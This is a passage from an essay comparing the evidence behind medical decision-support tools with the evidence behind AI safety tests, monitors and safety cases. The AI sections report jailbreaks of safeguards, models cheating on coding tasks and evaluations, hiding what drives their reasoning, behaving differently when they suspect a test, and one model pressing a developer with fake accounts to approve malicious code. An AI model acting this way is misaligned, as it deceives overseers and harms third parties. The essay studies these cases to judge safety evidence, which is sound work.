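*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) presents a quick method for explaining how a Bayesian network reaches a prediction. The software removes one finding at a time, recalculates the prediction, and lists the findings that made the most difference, for and against. Two further levels of detail show how the findings affected intermediate variables, such as the severity of the injury.

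The method can miss important evidence when findings overlap. In the earlier appendicitis example, where tenderness only repeats the information from the pain, removing either finding leaves the probability at 0.63. The software would therefore give both findings an influence of zero, although together they raised the probability from 0.30.

Kyrimi and colleagues tested the explanations on 16 clinicians, using ten real cases of injured patients, some of whom had a blood-clotting disorder. Each clinician saw the network's prediction alone for half the cases and with an explanation for the other half. The explanations did not increase trust (p = 0.82). With explanations, clinicians rated the disorder as more likely in patients who had it (p = 0.048), but nobody changed what they planned to do next. The clinicians were very experienced and emergency treatment is fairly standard, so there may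 have been little to change. The researchers had also chosen only cases that the network got right, so the study could not show whether explanations help doctors notice its mistakes.

### What physicians said they wanted

In 1980 the MYCIN team asked doctors about explanations. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe) reports answers from 146 physicians. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors who were not taking the course.

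The questionnaire covered which uses of computers the physicians would accept, how they expected consultation programs to affect medicine, and what such programs should be able to do. In the last part, physicians rated 15 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for some of these statements.

| A consultation program should… | Average rating |
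|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to voice commands and not require typing | 0.26 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, physicians ranked explanation first among the features they wanted and did not insist on perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if the advice was good. But the survey recorded only opinions about programs most respondents had never used. Respondents also gave up nothing by asking for a feature, so a doctor could ask for explanations without saying how many minutes she would spend reading them.

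The low rating for ease of use is a reason to doubt that the ranking predicts behaviour. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but its builders never put it into clinical use, partly because it took so long to run. ONCOCIN, which was much quicker, was used in one clinic.

Other systems fit the survey badly too. Hospitals routinely use programs that read electrocardiograms and print a diagnosis with little explanation of how they reached it, and hundreds bought Epic's proprietary sepsis model. Builders of Bayesian networks often praise the networks' interpretable structure, yet Kyrimi and colleagues found little evidence that clinics had adopted any. Explanations are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for routine use.

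Clinicians still ask for explanations. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, they said they needed to know why a program had flagged a patient as high-risk before deciding whether and how to act.

### Experiments with clinicians

One hope for explanations is that they will help doctors reject bad advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial from 2023 that tested this with models the researchers had deliberately biased. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced it.

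| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from biased advice, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This is surprising because some of the explanations showed the fault directly. For patients over 80, for example, they showed that a biased model was relying on low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. To notice the fault, a clinician had to recognise what the highlighted area was and realise that it should not have affected the model's output. Many probably lacked the training to do this or didn't look closely enough.

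Smaller studies have also found that most of the benefit comes from the prediction itself. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw similar images from the model's training, though this further drop could easily be due to chance. Average trust and reliance did not change significantly, but individuals reacted very differently. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

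*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

Explanations in ordinary language might work better than highlighted images. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, some with help from the language model GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only its answer. But GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so some of the radiologists' gain may have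 come from better answers.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether GPT-4 was correct. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect, but this also removed many of the cases where its help could have made a difference.

The format also affected how often radiologists followed bad advice. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed that choice 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw a single answer or step-by-step reasoning. A brief, plausible justification can therefore make bad advice more persuasive.

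Results in reviews are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Ten studies looked at attitudes such as trust, which explanations improved in four, worsened in three and did not affect in three. A loss of trust can be desirable, since a doctor should trust a faulty model less once she sees how it works. Some of the evidence is also weak. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

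All these experiments showed clinicians advice and measured what they did with it. The experiments didn't test whether doctors who are free to ignore a program would open it more often if it explained its advice. The belief that explanations increase adoption still rests mainly on what doctors say.

### What staff at an AI developer need explained

At an AI developer, "explanation" can mean several things. An engineer may want to know why a model misbehaved so she can correct its training. A person responding to a monitor's alarm needs to know what set it off. A manager needs to know why a test score should delay a release.

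A record of what the model did is often enough to explain an alarm. Someone with 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, as at OpenAI, will get more from a log showing that the model connected to an outside computer than from a diagram of the monitor's calculations. A log also avoids the problem that different methods can produce different explanations for the same alert, which *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* explored with Australian critical care clinicians.

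A model's written reasoning can also help monitors catch misbehavior. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested monitors on a model that had learned two ways to cheat at coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

But this reasoning is less faithful than MYCIN's displays of its rules, which were shallow but true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. A language model can therefore write a clear and convincing explanation that leaves out what determined its answer.

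Test scores raise different problems. xAI released a coding model that had failed its honesty limit, and argued that the limit didn't apply. Knowing how the model produced its lies would not have settled that argument. Anthropic's quick biology tests were ambiguous because nobody could say how much a high score increased real-world danger, which also has little to do with how the model works inside.

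### Interpretability in audits and production

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help developers check whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguished artificial situations from realistic ones. According to the model's system card, researchers then suppressed those patterns and repeated some of the tests. In some cases the model behaved worse, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test. The audit gave Anthropic a better idea of how far to trust its test scores, but the company still considered the model better aligned than its predecessors and released it.

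Production systems check a model's internal activity mostly because doing so takes little computation. Anthropic's two-stage safeguard and OpenAI's monitoring pipeline both start with this check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by János Kramár and colleagues (2026) describes similar work at Google. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, using examples labelled harmful or harmless. It adds little computation because the main model has already produced the activity. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes performed poorly on long inputs, and they designed better ones. They got the best balance of accuracy and computation by combining probes with a language model that checks the text. Their findings informed the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini.

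A probe produces a score but gives no reason for it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tested sparse autoencoders, which are easier to interpret because they split a model's activity into many features that people can often label. In a March 2025 report on negative results, the team compared the two methods for detecting harmful requests. Simple probes worked better, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training examples, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team thus preferred the more accurate detector to the one that offered more explanation.

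Detailed explanations are more useful to engineers who want to know why a model misbehaves, but even for them, simpler methods can work better. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models hidden bad habits, such as flattering users, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Some tools that did well on their own did not make the agent more successful. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts and showed its responses. Human engineers looking for faults that arose naturally might get different results.

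## Proof of benefit, transfer to new settings and upkeep

Hospitals that turned down the Leeds program may have been right. Its developers had shown that it diagnosed patients well in Leeds. Other hospitals needed to know whether it would work with their own doctors and patients, and whether those patients would be better off. Good evidence on both points arrived late, and most of it was discouraging.

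*Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) brought this evidence together for Britain's National Health Service. The reviewers included James Wellwood, who had led the largest randomised trial of the Leeds program, so they were not hostile outsiders.

### Accuracy away from home

The review covers 32 studies of how accurately various tools diagnosed appendicitis. Thirteen of the studies gave error rates for both the tool and unaided doctors. In those studies, the tools wrongly diagnosed appendicitis 38% less often than the doctors did, but they may have missed 34% more real cases (confidence interval from 7% fewer to 93% more). In the four studies that the reviewers considered high quality, neither difference was statistically significant.

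Liu and colleagues compared results across studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a patient who has appendicitis divided by the odds in a patient who doesn't. A tool that is right for 90% of patients in both groups has a ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81, while a coin toss has a ratio of 1.

The ratio was 8.2 times higher when researchers tested a tool in the hospital where it was built than when they tested it elsewhere (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 21.7). It was 3.0 times higher when the developers did the testing than when others did (1.3 to 6.8). By these figures, a tool that is right 90% of the time in its home hospital would be right about 76% of the time in another one. If its developers measured 90%, someone else would measure about 84%. The two effects probably overlap, because developers usually test a tool in their own hospital. The reviewers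 had too few studies to analyse both factors together.

Later studies also gave worse results, with the ratio falling by about 12% a year. In 1972 the Leeds program's own team tested it twice and got ratios of 2,854 and 1,941. An independent test in 1987 gave 2.88, the ratio for a tool that is right about 63% of the time in both groups. Unaided doctors showed no such decline, so it seems unlikely that patients had become harder to diagnose.

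A program can do worse in a new hospital because the patients there are different. In one British sample, 26% of patients admitted straight to a surgical ward had appendicitis, compared with only 6% of patients in Wellwood's trial. If a finding is four times as likely in appendicitis as in other conditions, a patient with that finding has a 59% chance of appendicitis in the surgical ward sample but a 20% chance in the trial. A program that kept the surgical ward's prior would greatly overestimate the chance of appendicitis in the trial's patients.

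### Testing the computer against paper

Wellwood and colleagues randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to four groups, which saw 5,193 patients in total. The first group worked as usual. The second filled in structured paper forms that prompted them for each relevant finding. The third used the forms and received the Leeds program's output. The fourth did the same and also met monthly to review their results.

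| What the doctors had | Patients | Appendicitis cases they recognised | Patients admitted | Burst appendix | Operation that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Forms and program | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Forms, program and feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The clearest effect was on admissions, which fell when doctors used the forms and fell further with the feedback meetings. Adding the program to the forms did not change them. Doctors with some kind of help also recognised more cases of appendicitis, but this could be chance. Liu and colleagues call the increase significant in their text, but their table gives a p-value of 0.07 after correcting for differences between doctors.

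The trial can't rule out a benefit to patients. Only 46 of the 5,193 patients had a burst appendix, so even a halving of that risk could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The program also had a limited chance to help, because doctors saw its output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases. But if it had reduced admissions in those cases, the third group should have shown some reduction overall.

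In their review, Liu and colleagues concluded that a paper checklist was probably 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer tool. The trial had found a similar benefit from both, so they compared shop prices from December 2004. A handheld computer that could run such a program cost £70 to £450, and a sheet of paper cost less than 50 pence.

The figure overstates paper's advantage because a hospital can use one computer for many patients. A £450 computer that lasts for 900 patients costs 50 pence per patient, the same as the paper. The reviewers also left out the cost of developing and maintaining the software, which would count against the computer. Doctors' time would too, since in the trial they spent about five minutes on the computer and three on a form. Paper was very likely the better buy, but by a much smaller factor.

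De Dombal had reached a far more favourable result by comparing the program with ordinary care. He estimated that it would save the National Health Service £28 million a year, at a cost of £3,000 per computer and £3,000 a year for a part-time assistant. The forms alone would have produced some of those savings.

### Sutton's critique and the reply from Airedale

Three years before Wellwood's trial appeared, Sutton (1989) accepted in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that patients did better after hospitals introduced the program, but argued that much of the benefit came from structured data collection and some from feedback to doctors. He thought the computer itself was less accurate than clinicians, and that bias and selective reporting had flawed the studies. He thought future work should concentrate on forms and feedback.

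A later reanalysis of the eight-hospital trial supports him. Of the 27-point improvement in accuracy after six months, Friedman and Wyatt attributed about 14 points to the forms, 13 to feedback and 1 to the computer's advice. These figures are rough because the hospitals had followed different protocols. Wellwood's randomised trial is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

In Wellwood's trial, the doctors who had only the forms used them in 65% of eligible cases. This counts against the objection that doctors fill in forms carefully only because a computer needs the data.

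Supporters of the program could also point to Airedale, a district general hospital in Yorkshire. *Twelve Years' Experience of Computer-Aided Diagnosis in a District General Hospital*, published in 1990 by McAdam and colleagues, including de Dombal, shows that an ordinary hospital could keep the program going for a long time. It does less to answer Sutton, because the program came with structured forms, and one hospital's record can't separate the effects of the two.

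Elsewhere, doctors' interest often faded. Across six papers, doctors used tools for abdominal pain in 10% to 77% of cases. The 77% was for paper forms in the eight-hospital trial. The 10% came from a hospital where doctors at first used the Leeds program in 64% of cases but gradually lost interest. Use of a different program rose from 15% to 44% after its builders moved it to a personal computer and cut the time per case from six minutes to two, although the second study involved different doctors.

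The doctors in Wellwood's trial skipped the computer when they were overworked or the case was too easy. Skipping it in easy cases was probably sensible. A hospital could also defend rejecting the computer, but if it rejected the forms too, it gave up the cheap part that worked.

### TREAT, a Bayesian network with a randomised trial

Lack of proof can't be the whole explanation, because at least one Bayesian network, TREAT, had good evidence behind it. TREAT relates a patient's signs and symptoms to the bacteria that may be causing an infection, and recommends antibiotics. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial with 2,326 patients that compared wards with and without the program. Doctors chose an appropriate antibiotic for 73% of patients on the wards with TREAT and 64% on the others, a difference of about one patient in 11.

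Among patients who received one of TREAT's first three recommendations, the figure was 85%. This is weaker evidence, because doctors decided when to follow the program and may have followed it mostly in straightforward cases. Better prescribing also doesn't always make patients healthier, as the Dutch study of electronic prescribing found.

The program's successful trial evidently did not lead to wide use. A Danish company, Treat Systems, later sold a version of it, but *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* still describes using Bayesian networks to guide treatment in real time as an emerging field.

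One program's success is weak evidence that the next will work. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a study by Scott and colleagues, who switched on a warning system for septic shock at different sites in random order. The rate of early treatment was almost the same with visible warnings (39.0%) as without them (38.9%). In a study by Gallo and colleagues, an alert about patients who were getting worse prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet and discuss them. For patients close to the alert's threshold, escalations in care fell by 10.4 percentage points. The meeting may have mattered more than the prediction. Hospitals that read about the failure of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan had good reason to ask for local evidence before buying a similar system.

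### Keeping medical knowledge current

A program that works when a hospital buys it can become dangerous if nobody updates it. MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in late 1978, and according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its drug information was badly out of date within five years. In that time, a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the best treatment for several common infections, because they work against a wide range of bacteria and are less toxic than older drugs. MYCIN could still apply its rules as well as before, but it could not recommend the new drugs because its rules did not include them.

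Adding new drugs to MYCIN would have required someone to work out which bacteria each drug covers, when to prefer it and how to adjust the dose, and then to check the effect on hundreds of existing rules. A hospital that adopted such a program would therefore always need experts, or a supplier that employed them.

Programs that learn from past patients have a version of the same problem. The Leeds program's original frequencies described a mix of patients and tests that gradually disappeared. Perforated ulcers were once the second most common reason for surgery in patients with acute abdominal pain, but have since become rare. Hospitals now also have CT scans and ultrasound, which most doctors lacked in the early 1970s.

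### What the evidence on AI safety tools measures

Public evidence that AI safety tools reduce harm is weaker than the evidence for the Leeds program. Most of the evidence for AI tools shows how a tool performs on a test, often run by the company that built the tool.

Some of the best independent evidence of benefit is for the safeguards on public products. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports on attempts by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Finding one took AISI's testers minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still got past every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. The testers had not built the safeguards, which removes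 one source of bias. But they measured how much work an expert needs to do to get past the safeguards, and nobody knows how many would-be attackers that work deters.

Evidence for monitors comes mostly from replayed or staged misbehaviour. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is closer to evidence of benefit, because a monitor detected a real breach and people then stopped the work. But one incident can't show how much harm the alarm prevented. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits.

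Evaluations can reduce harm only through what a company does with the results. OpenAI, for example, acted on a bad result when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody can observe the harm the model would have done.

AI safety lacks something like Wellwood's forms-only group. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why this matters. The institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside its task that affected real people or organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious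 Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming most of its evaluations: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. AISI made all three together, so it won't be able to tell from later results which of them helped. Cutting off the internet would probably have prevented the harm in July without any monitor. Simple isolation may play the role in AI safety that paper forms played in medicine, with sophisticated monitors adding less than their builders expect. But isolation offers less protection once people use a model, as at OpenAI.

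### Tests that wear out

A test of dangerous abilities is most useful while models fail it. If a model can't complete the steps of a cyberattack under good conditions, it probably can't carry out the attack in the real world. Once a model passes, the result is ambiguous, as with Anthropic's quick biology tests. When every new model scores close to 100%, the test also can't show which model is more capable, so somebody has to write a harder test. This upkeep is like adding new drugs to MYCIN, but it is needed much more often because developers release new models every few months.

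Models can also get a good score by cheating. AISI built a monitor to detect this and checked it against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A tester who looked only at the final scores might have learned little about the model's honesty or skill.

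A monitor tested on one model could also lose much of its benefit on the next, even if the company doesn't change the monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. For example, a model's written reasoning can become less informative. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment with coding tasks, a monitor caught much less cheating without that reasoning.

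### Models that suspect a test

The Leeds program did best in the hospital where its developers tested it. A language model may behave best in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

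A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from one of the company's audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of how the model would have behaved without this suspicion. A safety test makes the model look better than it is if suspicion makes it more careful, and worse if it decides that nothing is real and it can do as it likes.

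The AISI incident is a reason not to assume that a model looks worse when it suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that this would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nobody could get hurt.

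Anthropic investigated the same incident separately, and it is rare for two organisations to check the same behaviour. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Until someone settles that, a better score for a new model is only weak evidence that the model is safer. Rao and colleagues also note that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so even a valid test samples only some of what it might do.

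### Safety cases borrowed from engineering

A developer could combine its test results, safeguards and monitoring into a safety case, as OpenAI has proposed. Advocates often cite in support industries such as nuclear power, for which Britain formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers use the term but omit much of the method.

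Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. Safety engineers start a safety case when they start developing a system, and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a model, and are based on the argument that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft, in their comparison, are safe because engineers reduced the risks at every stage of design, and not merely because test planes didn't crash. A fuller safety case for an AI model might explain how its developers changed the training to limit how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

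They also criticize how researchers construct the arguments. One published outline supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without the argument that should connect them. A model's failure on a hacking test would support that claim only if the test was hard enough and the model had performed as well as it could.

Some AI researchers would prefer to do without safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite his view and reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development. A badly done safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision the company has already made.

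Defenders of the AI versions can answer that the field is only a few years old and already moving in this direction. One of the frameworks that Feakins and colleagues criticise says that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training, and OpenAI's September proposal covers training as well as release. The technologies also differ, because an engineer can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they have to rely more on tests. Developers should still justify the choices they do control, such as whether a model in training can reach the internet.

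Neither side has shown how many accidents safety cases prevent. Decades of use in nuclear power show that an industry can adopt them. But an AI developer that took this as proof that safety cases would work for its models would make much the same mistake as a hospital that bought the Leeds program because of its results in Leeds.

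## Legal liability

A doctor may have to defend her use of a decision-support program in court. In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Much depends on whether the program's advice was right and whether the doctor followed it.

| | She followed the advice | She ignored the advice |
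|---|---|---|
| The advice was right | The patient probably does well, so there is little to sue over | The patient may be harmed, and the record may contain a correct warning that she rejected |
| The advice was wrong | The patient may be harmed, and she has to explain why she trusted the program | The patient probably avoids the harm, and nobody sues |

Most lawsuits would come from the two cases in which a patient is injured. A doctor who never opens the program avoids both, so liability could discourage her from using even a program that is usually right.

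### Custom as the standard of care

American courts traditionally asked whether a doctor had shown the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally possess, and expert witnesses told the jury what the usual practice was. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that this rule discourages doctors from following AI. If a program recommends 4,500 milligrams of a chemotherapy drug, five times the usual dose, a doctor who gives that dose and harms the patient has departed from usual practice. If she gives the usual 900 milligrams, she is protected because she followed usual practice, even if the program was right. On this theory, following a program carries the most legal risk when its advice would change what the doctor does.

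Once most doctors use the program, the rule favours using it, because a doctor who ignores it departs from custom. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes medical AI as still in transition to that stage, since using it is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

Courts sometimes hold defendants liable even when they followed the usual practice in their field. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although carrying them was not yet general practice. In 1974 Washington State's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, which the profession did not routinely give to patients her age. Some American states have since replaced custom with a "reasonable physician" standard, which gives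 juries more room to find the usual practice inadequate.

Legal writers began discussing medical programs in the early 1980s, and one of their main questions was whether a court would treat a program as a product or as part of a doctor's service. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, while a professional is normally liable only for carelessness. Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's builders, discussed these questions with two colleagues in 1985. Because a doctor could reject the program's advice before it affected the patient, she was the obvious person to sue.

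Courts are still generally reluctant to hold software developers liable instead of clinicians, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the United Kingdom and Ireland. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

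Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, but an older case, Baker v. Arbor Drugs, is similar. A pharmacy chain had advertised a computer system that detected dangerous drug interactions. The system flagged one, a technician overrode the warning, and the patient had a stroke. In 1996 a Michigan appeals court let the claim against the chain go ahead because the chain had taken on a duty of care by adopting and advertising the system. A business can therefore take on a legal duty by promoting a safety tool.

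### How mock jurors judge doctors

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the theory about custom on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of the chemotherapy case and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

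| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected advice to give the usual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

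(Tacconelli and colleagues print the German physicians' second rating as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, lay people rated a doctor who rejected the program's advice to give an unusual dose slightly lower than one who followed it, and in the later samples there was no clear difference. The theory predicts that jurors would rate the doctor who rejected it higher. Custom still had some influence, since lay people rated the doctor highest when she followed advice to give the usual dose. In every sample, they rated her lowest when she rejected that advice, because she then went against both the program and custom.

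Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal advantage of following AI would grow as its use became more common. There is no sign of this so far. Among American adults, the gap between following and rejecting advice to give the usual dose fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The two surveys recruited people through different companies, so the fall may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

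In all four versions, the hospital already used the program routinely. As Tobia and colleagues acknowledge, they did not compare these doctors with one who had no AI advice, which is the comparison that matters most for adoption.

In a study of more than 1,300 participants by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had found it (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Bernstein thinks this could leave her worse off than if she had missed it without AI. But according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI. Telling them the AI's error rate also reduced perceived liability.

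In a follow-up, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that the AI had detected. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan once, compared with 53% if she had read it twice. But a second reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the tool. It is also unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist in court when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

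Grayson Baird, who worked on the follow-up, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that these attitudes give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI. Some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images, which would make a disagreement easy to prove. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested the effect of such records on a small group of radiologists at one hospital, using 90 chest X-rays. Incorrect AI results caused the radiologists to make mistakes, but fewer when they believed the results would be deleted from the patient's file. The radiologists could not be sued over the experiment, so the effect could be larger in practice.

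### Whether fear of lawsuits slowed adoption

Many doctors say they worry about liability. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combines four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents raised concerns about who is accountable for an AI's misdiagnosis. The share ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys. In one survey with many British respondents, 28% of all respondents were familiar with AI and 85% raised the concern. In another such survey, 77% were familiar with AI and 19% raised it. This suggests that the worry fades with familiarity, but two surveys can't establish that.

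Doctors may mention a fear of lawsuits in surveys even if it has little effect on what they do, and the history of medical technology gives reason to doubt that this fear stopped them from using decision support. Hospitals adopted programs that read electrocardiograms, and hundreds bought Epic's sepsis model, under the same American malpractice law that supposedly discouraged other programs. CT and MRI scanners also spread despite lawsuits. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who found that the first suit over CT came eight years after its introduction and the first over MRI came after four.

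Doctors routinely override drug alerts, which is even harder to reconcile with a strong fear of lawsuits. An override often leaves a record of the warning the doctor rejected, and doctors in that position looked very bad in the radiology experiments.

Clyma and Lancaster's interviewees also did not name lawsuits among the main causes of the Leeds program's decline. A good test would compare how quickly hospitals adopted the same program under stricter and more lenient malpractice laws. Without such a test, fear of liability looks more like a reason people gave than a proven cause of low adoption. That fear may become more important as claims appear. In September 2026, the barrister Daniel Sokol reported that the first claims in which AI may have played a part had reached NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service.

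### A developer's own test records

A doctor can avoid the risks of a program's advice by not using the program, but an AI developer may be liable for harm its model causes whether or not it ran any tests.

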